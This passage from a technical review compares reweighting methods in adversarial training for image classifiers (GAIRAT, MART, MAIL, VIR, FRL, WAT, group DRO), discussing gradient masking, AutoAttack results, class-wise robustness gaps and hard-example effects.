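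The lower figure comes from a network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained using the published code, so retraining may explain part of the gap. But they also tried multipliers from 0.01 to 100 on their own network, and accuracy was lowest at 10. The standard attack, which uses a multiplier of 1, therefore missed errors that a slightly different attack could find.

This is gradient masking, and Hitaj and colleagues explain that rescaling restores a useful gradient. An example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph the scores 0.2 for cat, 0.1 for dog and −0.1 for truck. To raise the loss, the gradient pushes up the score of each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Dog gets 55% of that push and truck gets 45%, even though dog is much closer to overtaking cat. Multiplying the scores by 10 turns them into 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and dog's share rises to 88%,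 so the attack wastes less effort on truck, which it is unlikely to reach.

Against an ordinary adversarially trained network, the standard attack was still stronger. Across the same range of multipliers, accuracy was lowest at 1 and was 52.61% at 10. When a network's scores are already far apart, multiplying them brings the probability of the correct class so close to one that the gradient almost vanishes.

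Running an attack for longer is a common way to check whether it is too weak, but it did not expose the problem here. GAIRAT's developers tried up to 100 PGD steps and found that the results had settled, and Hitaj and colleagues report that even 200 small steps made little difference. More steps do not help much if the gradient points in an unhelpful direction.

Attacks that don't use gradients provide separate evidence. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* tested large CIFAR-10 networks with Square Attack, which uses only a network's outputs. Square Attack reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 51.97%, while 100-step PGD reduced it only to 57.09%, even though PGD has full access to the network and should be at least as effective. Ordinary adversarial training showed the expected order, with 60.12% accuracy under Square Attack and 54.45% under PGD.

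GAIRAT did even worse under AutoAttack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports 32.57% accuracy for GAIRAT on a ResNet-18, compared with 48.57% for ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues measured 33.35% for GAIRAT, and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* reports 32.89%. Some of GAIRAT's developers worked on the first two evaluations, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the results.

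### Vulnerable to which attack?

Gao and colleagues argue that GAIRAT fails because which images look vulnerable depends on the attack used to measure vulnerability. PGD with cross-entropy lowers the probability of the correct class, so they use that probability to measure vulnerability to PGD. For the CW attack, which raises the probability of a wrong class, they use the correct class's probability minus the highest wrong one.

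These measures can rank images differently. Suppose a model gives one attacked image a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two. It gives a second attacked image 0.45 for the correct class and 0.50 and 0.05 for the others. Only the second image is misclassified. The PGD measure still ranks the first as more vulnerable (0.40 against 0.45), while the CW measure ranks the second as more vulnerable (−0.05 against 0.05).

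Gao and colleagues listed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to each of two attacks, and the lists differed substantially. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of all training images a weight below 0.2, so many images that were highly vulnerable to another attack had little influence on training.

The mismatch between attacks is a plausible but incomplete explanation. If it were the whole problem, training GAIRAT with the CW attack should have protected it against that attack, but when Gao and colleagues tried this, accuracy under CW still dropped. They conclude that GAIRAT's weight formula suits only PGD. Another possibility is that such extreme weights are harmful whichever attack the developer uses.

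An alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and CW. It gives more weight to whichever altered version is more damaging, and it sets a minimum total weight for each image so that none drops out of training.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack | LRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.57% | 32.57% | 48.60% |
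| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.84% | 38.74% | 47.65% |

LRAT repaired the damage but did not improve on equal weights under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it did gain 1.85 points under PGD and 0.75 under CW, the two attacks it trained on. The minimum weight helped a little; without it, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.80%.

A result in the GAIRAT paper fits the same pattern. GAIRAT, trained with 500,000 extra images, reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 59.53% of the method it modified. This version gave each image's PGD example weight $\omega$ and its CW example weight $1-\omega$. Every image therefore had the same total weight, so the version that stayed robust under AutoAttack never neglected safe images.

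### Gentler weights and better measures

MART, which Yisen Wang, Difan Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, weights only part of the loss. The unweighted part applies to every attacked image and penalises both a low probability for the correct class and a high probability for the most likely wrong class. The weighted part penalises changes in the prediction under attack and is multiplied by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class for the unaltered image. The multiplier is 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 0.7 when it is 0.3. An image with a small multiplier still contributes through the unweighted part.

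MAIL, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces GAIRAT's step count with a probability margin: the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other. With ten steps, the count can take only 11 values, while the margin varies continuously. The margin also doesn't depend on the path the attack took. The weight before normalisation is

$$\omega = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(m - \beta)}},$$

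where $m$ is the margin on the attacked image, $\gamma$ controls how steeply the weight falls and $\beta$ sets the margin at which it is one half.

Wang and colleagues used very different settings for two versions of MAIL. MAIL-AT, which modifies ordinary adversarial training, gives a weight of 0.5 to an image with a margin of −0.5 and a weight of 0.00005 to one with a margin of 0.5. MAIL-TRADES, which modifies TRADES, gives images with those margins weights of 0.73 and 0.27. It leaves the clean loss in TRADES unweighted.

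Under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, MAIL-AT, which uses steep weights, reached 44.22%, slightly below the 44.90% for ordinary adversarial training. MAIL-TRADES, which uses gentler weights, reached 50.60%, up from 48.10% for TRADES. Its gain shrank to half a point on a larger network, and it lost more than two points of clean accuracy on both networks. MAIL-AT was far ahead of GAIRAT, so a better measure of vulnerability clearly helped, but it did not make steep weights better than equal ones.

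Vulnerability-aware instance reweighting (VIR) uses the weight

$$\omega = \alpha e^{-\gamma p_y(x)} \times D(x, x') + \beta.$$

The first factor is large when the network is unsure about the unaltered image $x$. The second, $D$, measures how much its predictions change on the attacked image $x'$. The constant $\beta$ guarantees a minimum weight. The VIR experiments compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

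| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.12% | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| GAIRAT | 83.33% | 54.91% | 32.89% |
| MART | 80.32% | 54.03% | 47.61% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.32% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| VIR-AT | 84.59% | 56.42% | 48.21% |
| TRADES | 83.56% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| VIR-TRADES | 82.03% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

Every reweighting method beat its equal-weight counterpart by about 2.5 to 5 points under PGD, but most of those gains disappeared under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results are more reliable because, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out, gradient masking is unlikely to inflate them.

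Small differences in the table mean little, since VIR-AT's gain of 0.29 points over ordinary adversarial training is smaller than the 0.35-point spread between repeated runs of the latter. MAIL-AT's results under attack are identical to those Wang and colleagues published, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than a new run. Wang and colleagues also found that MART gained 3.5 points over ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, whereas here it lost 0.3. Most of that discrepancy comes from the baseline, whose accuracy differs by three points between the two papers, while MART's differs by less than one.

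The strongest evidence that giving vulnerable examples more weight helps comes from VIR-TRADES, which beat TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100, 4.4 on SVHN and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet. But the two methods also differ in how much they emphasise robustness overall. TRADES multiplies its robustness penalty by a constant, which was 4 for the ResNet-18 baseline. VIR-TRADES used a constant of 5 and also multiplied the penalty by a weight of at least 1.6 for each image. The published formula doesn't normalise these weights, so every image had a total multiplier of at least 8.

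A stronger penalty usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy did fall by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on SVHN, but it rose by 2.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, so this trade-off is unlikely to explain everything. Testing TRADES with the average multiplier applied to every image would separate the effect of a stronger penalty from the effect of giving vulnerable examples more weight.

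VIR's developers also tested the parts of their weighting formula separately. When they weighted images in ordinary adversarial training only by uncertainty about the unaltered image, PGD accuracy rose by 2.9 points but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Adding the other factor and the minimum weight eliminated the drop in AutoAttack accuracy. They suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL fail under strong attacks because they reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too much, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results on minimum weights.

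*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still repeats the original argument for GAIRAT and MAIL, that they make better use of a network's capacity. But *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard test, so the PGD results that originally supported GAIRAT no longer count as good evidence of robustness.

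### An attacker who chooses the targets

Ordinary robust accuracy counts every test image equally. This assumes that an attacker has no preference between them, but someone trying to get past a filter could submit only the inputs most likely to succeed. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* proposes a weighted minimax method for this threat. It multiplies each loss by

$$e^{-\alpha m},$$

where $m$ is again the probability margin on the attacked image and a larger $\alpha$ favours weak images more strongly. With $\alpha$ = 2, the largest possible weight is about 55 times the smallest, which is much gentler than GAIRAT.

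The same formula gives a weighted measure of accuracy, in which an image's weight represents the chance that the attacker chooses it. Suppose the network classifies one attacked image correctly with a margin of 0.5 and another wrongly with a margin of −0.5. Ordinary robust accuracy is 50%. With $\alpha$ = 2, the correctly classified image has a weight of 0.37 and the misclassified one has a weight of 2.72, so the weighted accuracy is 12%.

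On CIFAR-10, TRADES scored 53.38% under ordinary 20-step PGD and 19.78% by the weighted measure with $\alpha$ = 2. Adding the weights to training raised these figures to 54.10% and 23.62%. The method helped against the selective attacker it was designed for, but more than three-quarters of that attacker's attempts still succeeded. The gain under ordinary PGD was less than one percentage point, and the experiments did not include AutoAttack. A small PGD gain is weak evidence of robustness, since GAIRAT, MART and MAIL-AT all gained under PGD but lost under AutoAttack.

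The experiment clarifies that unequal weights make sense in principle when the attacker can choose among inputs. Average robust accuracy is then the wrong goal, and a developer may reasonably accept a lower average to have fewer very weak inputs. GAIRAT, however, aimed to improve the average.

### Do weights matter in a network that can fit everything?

Another doubt, from research on ordinary training, is that example weights may eventually stop having much effect. Suppose a model has one parameter and must give the same answer to two examples whose correct values are 0 and 1. With squared error and equal weights, the best answer is 0.5. Tripling the weight of the second example moves it to 0.75. A model with a separate parameter for each example can answer 0 and 1 exactly, and then the weights make no difference.

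In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether large networks behave like the second model. They trained networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relationship between the weights and the classifications. Penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

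They explain this by returning to the support vector machine. When a linear classifier can separate its training data, long training with cross-entropy moves its boundary towards that of a support vector machine, which depends on the positions of the examples and not on their weights. If the analogy behind GAIRAT holds, weights should therefore eventually stop mattering when the network can fit all its data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of this fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

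GAIRAT's weights change throughout training, whereas Byrd and Lipton's were fixed. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to changing weights. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) For a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples, the proof works roughly as follows:

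1. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. The parameters can therefore reach only points that differ from their starting values by some combination of those inputs.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such point fits all the data.
4. If training error goes to zero, the parameters must end up at that point, whatever the weights were along the way.

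Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared error, provided the example weights settle at positive values and training continues long enough. For classification losses such as cross-entropy, their result also requires a penalty on large parameters. They show that this penalty can preserve the effect of the example weights only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse.

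These theorems do not directly apply to the adversarial training described here. The GAIRAT paper reports that error on attacked images stays above zero, which was its reason for treating capacity as limited. The attacked inputs also change at every step, so there is no fixed set of points to fit. And training stops after about 100 passes, while an image with a weight of 0.00005 would need an extremely long time to have its full influence. In the experiments, GAIRAT's weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 15 points, so weights still matter under these conditions.

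The theory suggests that reweighting will matter less if larger networks or longer training bring adversarial training error close to zero. Zhai and colleagues' other recommendations would then become more relevant, which are to change the loss so that weights keep their influence, require larger margins for groups the model handles badly, or use more data and a better starting network. The recommendation to use more data fits the earlier evidence that generated images improve robustness without special weights.

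## What happens when training concentrates on a weak class or region?

An adversarially trained network can have a respectable average robust accuracy and still be nearly defenceless on one class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a budget of 8/255. Its average robust accuracy was 43.6%, but the classes differed widely:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
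|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Under ordinary training, every class in CIFAR-10 had zero robust accuracy. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 points for cats, while clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 points for cats. A shortage of cat images can't explain the gap, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class.

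Xu and colleagues prove that a gap like this can arise when one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line. The compact class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a single threshold, and an attacker can move any point by 1.

| Threshold | What it minimises | Clean error, compact and spread-out | Error under attack, compact and spread-out |
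|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | average clean error | 5% and 12% | 25% and 25% |
| 0.24 | average error under attack | 1% and 19% | 11% and 35% |

Training against the attack lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but raises the error on the spread-out class. The example explains the direction of the effect, but not how large it should be in a real network.

### Region adversarial training

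Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, concentrate on the region of inputs that a network assigns to one chosen class. They aim to keep images of other classes out of that region, rather than to protect the images of a weak class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes earlier work that also distinguishes between classes that are easier to attack and classes that are more likely to be the wrong answer after an attack. Guarding one region makes sense when some errors are more serious than others. For example, labelling malware as harmless is worse than assigning it to the wrong malware family.

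Region adversarial training works as follows:

1. Choose a target class, such as "frog", and start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to a training image of another class. If the network doesn't yet predict "frog", find the smallest extra change that makes it do so, and add that change to the perturbation.
3. Continue through the images, clipping the perturbation to the budget at intervals, until it turns a chosen share of them into "frogs".
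4. Add the finished perturbation to the training images that the network assigns to other classes, and keep their correct labels.
5. Retrain the network on a mixture of these images and original ones.

The search looks for a single perturbation to apply to every image, so it needs little data. Without the clipping, a perturbation computed from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images fooled the network on 98.67% of validation images.

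Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained a network separately for each of the ten target classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the perturbed test images averaged 10.34% before retraining and rose above 72% for every target, not far below the original network's 77.74% on clean images. On MNIST, it rose from an average of 3.09% to over 98%. But the tests seem to reuse the perturbation from training, and training on thousands of images with one fixed pattern may only make a network insensitive to that pattern.

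Region training improved accuracy against all four attacks that were tested but not used in training: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the CW attack and an older universal perturbation. Against the fast gradient sign method, it helped almost as much as training on that attack did.

These tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. For PGD and CW, Wang, Chen and colleagues altered each image until the attack succeeded, so the original network scored zero. The retrained network scored above zero, so they can't have run the same unlimited attack against it. The old adversarial examples stopped working, but new ones might still succeed. The researchers did not test AutoAttack. They also don't give separate figures for the other nine classes, so the effect on those classes of protecting one region is unknown.

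### Methods that raise the worst class

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), protects the images of weak classes. It divides a class's robust error into clean errors and boundary errors, in which the network classifies an image correctly until an attack changes it. For instance, the cat class's robust error of 82.7% is 34.8% clean error plus 47.9% boundary error.

FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures both errors on validation images. When a class does worse than average by more than a set tolerance, FRL can increase the weight of that class's loss ("reweight") or train the class with a larger perturbation budget ("remargin"), up to 16/255. These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD with a tolerance of 5 points:

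| Training | Average clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 80.4% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, reweight | 84.0% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, remargin | 83.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The combination beats PGD training on both worst-class and average robustness, but some of the gain in average robustness comes from the larger budgets. Compared with TRADES, it gains 8.1 points on the worst class and loses 3.4 on average. Changing the weights alone can leave a class little more robust. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight of boundary errors for the deer class, those errors fell but the clean error rose.

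Worst-class adversarial training, or WAT, sets the weights from each class's record so far. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, add up the validation losses of class $k$ over all previous passes through the data and use

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_k^{i}\right),$$

where $t$ is the current pass and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour bad classes. They treat the average loss over all classes as an extra class, which keeps some weight on the whole dataset. Leaving that term out, suppose cats, dogs and trucks have accumulated losses of 20, 18 and 12. With $\eta$ = 0.1, they get 44%, 36% and 20% of the weight. With $\eta$ = 0.5, cats get 72% and trucks about 1%.

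Li and Liu compared several methods on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Cost-sensitive learning, in this table, weights classes according to their robust accuracy.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean | Average robust | Worst-class robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.11% | 48.64% | 21.7% |
| FRL, reweight | 81.75% | 46.08% | 25.4% |
| FRL, both | 80.69% | 45.94% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive learning | 76.29% | 40.32% | 29.2% |
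| WAT | 80.98% | 46.04% | 30.1% |

WAT raised the worst class by 8.4 points and lowered the average by 2.6. On a larger network, it raised the worst class by 9.8 points and lowered the average by 2.1. Strengthening the weighting on the ResNet-18 by raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 added 1 point to the worst class but took another 2.1 from the average.

Small differences in the last column mean little because each CIFAR-10 class has only 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone is about 1.5 points at 30% accuracy. WAT's lead over cost-sensitive learning on the worst class is smaller than that, but its 5.7-point lead in average accuracy is convincing. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 100 test images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by one point.

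*CFA* (2023) reports that worst-class robustness can also swing by nearly 10 points between consecutive passes through the training data. To reduce this noise, *DAFA* (2024) averages its results over the last five passes of three separate runs.

Researchers also disagree about whether hard classes should get a larger or smaller budget. FRL gives them a larger one, which can reduce boundary errors. CFA, or class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training, gives them a smaller one, which protects clean accuracy, an upper limit on robust accuracy. CFA also adjusts regularisation strength for each class and changes how weight averaging works. DAFA adjusts both budgets and loss weights, shifting weight from easy classes to hard ones according to how similar the classes are.

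Raising average robustness doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between classes. *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) gave ImageNet training images extra labels identifying the transformation applied to each one, and did not target weak classes.

| Training | Clean error | Spread across classes, clean | Error under PGD | Spread across classes, PGD |
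|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 15.65 | 94.06% | 4.71 |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 17.78 | 70.32% | 15.77 |
| Adversarial with extra labels | 26.70% | 16.76 | 32.70% | 15.33 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the class error rates, in percentage points. Under attack, it is lowest for the ordinary network because that network misclassifies nearly every input, so a small spread does not by itself mean that a network performs well. The extra labels more than halved the average error under attack but barely changed the spread.

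Even the drop in average error is doubtful. It implies 67.3% robust accuracy at a stated budget of 0.03, or almost 8/255. Huang, Chen and Lin's best ImageNet network reached only 56.42% under AutoAttack at about half that budget, 4/255. Amerehi and Healy used only the PGD attack, which probably missed many errors.

### Optimising for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, makes the worst group the explicit objective:

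$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The developer defines the groups in advance, and they need not be classes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by recognising the background.

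The group DRO training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, rescales the weights to add to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. WAT uses a similar rule. Group DRO does not alter the inputs, but a developer can combine it with an attack that does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, with classes as the groups. They report that two passes of fine-tuning can make a robust network's accuracy more even across classes without reducing its overall clean or robust accuracy.

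Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks usually needed strong regularisation for group DRO to work. They tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The figures are test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary, long training | Group DRO, long training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
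|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After long training, the networks fitted practically every training example in every group. The worst group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve, even though the network still failed on new examples from that group. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with a gain of 17 points. When training stops early, the network can't fit every group perfectly, and doing better on one group means doing worse on another. Ordinary training then does poorly on the rare group, while group DRO does better on it but lowers average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. A much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

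Class weights may work in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without such drastic regularisation because the networks don't fit all their attacked training images.

Fixed weights were less reliable than weights that respond to the loss. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, giving every group equal total weight reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal weighting reached 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most adversarial training methods for choosing class weights by rules of thumb, and proposes optimising the weights together with the network.

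### Does the weak class stay the same?

When training treats all classes equally, the same class tends to be weakest in different networks. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a guaranteed minimum level of robustness for each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks. Cats were the weakest class in 13 networks, and cars were the strongest in ten. Because the networks were trained with several methods, Shah and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data. More robust networks also tended to have larger gaps in robustness between classes, partly because a network with no robustness has no gap.

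A class that is consistently the weakest when training treats all classes equally may stop being the weakest once training favours it. In the threshold example, lowering the threshold from 0.24 to −0.33 gives both classes an error of 25% under attack. Lowering it further makes the compact class the weaker one, and the worst-class error rises again.

Li and Liu found a similar turning point on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight of the weakest class from 0.05 to 0.15 greatly improved worst-class robust accuracy and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 made both figures worse, most likely because the other nine classes had to share less weight and one of them became the weakest.

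Sagawa and colleagues observed the shift when they gave small groups extra priority by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C$ = 2, accuracy was balanced across the Waterbirds groups. With $C$ = 4, accuracy rose for waterbirds on land but fell for larger groups, such as landbirds on land. A developer therefore needs to keep measuring every class during training, as FRL and WAT do, rather than choose one class to focus on at the start.

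The weak region can also depend on the attack. When Wang, Chen and colleagues pushed images from each CIFAR-10 class towards every other class, their universal perturbations succeeded about equally often for all pairs, while the fast gradient sign method succeeded far more often for some pairs than others. A developer who used only the fast gradient sign method to choose a region to train on could leave other regions open to the universal perturbations.

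## When do the hardest examples make training worse?

A classifier can handle an example badly because its decision boundary is slightly out of place or because the example is misleading, and a search for low margins or high losses finds both kinds. Suppose a photograph plainly shows a cat, but the network scores it 1.2 for cat and 1.5 for dog, a margin of −0.3. Training on it should move the boundary in a useful direction. Another photograph with the same scores and margin might show a dog that somebody labelled "cat" by mistake. The network can fit that label only by learning something false. Ambiguous or very unusual images cause a similar problem, since fitting them may teach the network little about other images.

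### Boosting and wrong labels

Boosting, an older family of learning methods that combine simple classifiers into a weighted vote, ran into this problem in the 1990s. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, builds the vote in rounds and concentrates on the examples that the vote currently gets wrong. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin is the label times the vote, and an example's weight is proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with a margin of −2 therefore gets about 55 times the weight of one with a margin of 2. If the first example is mislabeled, its margin becomes more negative as the vote improves, and AdaBoost gives it even more weight.

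LogitBoost, a variant based on the gentler logistic loss, would give these two examples weights of 0.12 and 0.88. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that LogitBoost is much less sensitive to wrong labels than AdaBoost because its loss grows only about linearly for very negative margins.

But Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that gentler weights do not solve the problem. Their theorem covers boosters that minimise a convex loss, whose slope never flattens as the margin becomes more negative. For any such loss and any rate of random label errors below one half, they construct a dataset that is easy to learn with correct labels, but on which the booster gets half the examples wrong after training with noisy labels.

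The dataset has only four examples, all with the true label +1, and the vote is a weighted sum of their two coordinates:

- One example is at $(1, 0)$, far from the boundary.
- Two are at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, close to it.
- One is at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$.

A vote that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right. Suppose instead that $\gamma$ = 0.05 and 10% of the copies of each example are mislabelled. AdaBoost's average loss is then lowest when the coordinates have weights of about 1.27 and 2.01. The two examples at (0.05, −0.05) get a vote of 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01) = −0.037, which is wrong. A much larger first weight would fix them, but it would greatly increase the loss on the mislabelled copies of (1, 0). Raising the second weight avoids that increase, and it helps the example at (0.05, 0.25) more than it hurts the other two.

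Neither stopping early nor limiting the total size of the weights prevents the failure. One remedy is a non-convex loss, which can level off so that the algorithm stops trying to fit examples it is unlikely to classify correctly. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a booster of this kind, coped with noisy labels.

The theorem does not transfer directly to neural networks. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) traces the failure to the restriction to linear votes, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. A neural network is far more flexible, so it can fit a wrong label without moving its whole boundary, but it may then memorise the bad example.

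### Robust accuracy falls while training continues

Ordinary networks can memorise their training data with little apparent harm, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks cannot. They measured the robust error rate on test images under PGD throughout training and compared its lowest point with its final value.

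| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. The peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. From then on, the robust loss kept falling on training images but rising on test images.

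Stopping training at the right moment recovers most of the lost robustness. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to choose that moment and got a robust error of 46.9% on a smaller network, against 46.7% at its best point. Cutout, MixUp and penalties on large parameters did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust, but they overfitted too. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, gave a clear further improvement, reducing robust error to 40.2%.

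### Removing the hardest images

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hardest images cause part of this decline. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 90 passes through the data and recorded how often it misclassified each unaltered training image. They then removed the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 images and continued training. For the final test, they used Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack designed for reliable evaluation.

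| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing the easiest images left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, even though the network already handles those images well.

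Robust accuracy improved as the hardest images were removed, until about 20% of the images were gone, and then began to fall. The best share to remove also depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 8/255 and by 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

Some of the benefit may come from changing the mix of classes, because the hardest images come disproportionately from classes such as cats and birds. When Lee and colleagues trained with TRADES and left out the hardest 10% of images overall, robust accuracy rose from 54.08% to 54.64%. Leaving out the hardest 10% of each class instead raised it only to 54.22%. Either the harmful images are concentrated in a few classes, or having fewer images of those classes helps in itself.

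In a second experiment, they trained networks from scratch on only 10,000 images:

| Training | Clean, easiest images | Clean, hardest images | Robust, easiest images | Robust, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.46% | 77.60% | not measured | not measured |
| PGD, budget 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% | 62.00% | 22.54% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

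Adversarial training on the hardest images at the usual budget did worse than random guessing, which would give 10% with ten classes. Yet ordinary training on hard images worked almost as well as on easy ones. This is evidence against most of the hard images being mislabelled, since a network trained mainly on wrong labels should do badly on a correctly labelled test. More likely, many of them have correct labels but lack features that reliably identify their class under attack.

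### The memorisation account

Lee and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model that has three kinds of features. A robust feature still indicates the class after an attack, while an attacker can reverse a non-robust one. A memorisation feature identifies particular training images, so it withstands attacks on those images but not on new ones. Their central assumption is that hard images have only non-robust and memorisation features.

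In this model, adversarial training ignores the non-robust features. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard images, it gives the other two features the weights

$$w_{\text{robust}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}, \qquad w_{\text{memorised}} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

With 40,000 normal images and 10,000 hard ones, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. With 25,000 of each, both weights are 0.71. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test images but raises clean accuracy on the hard ones.

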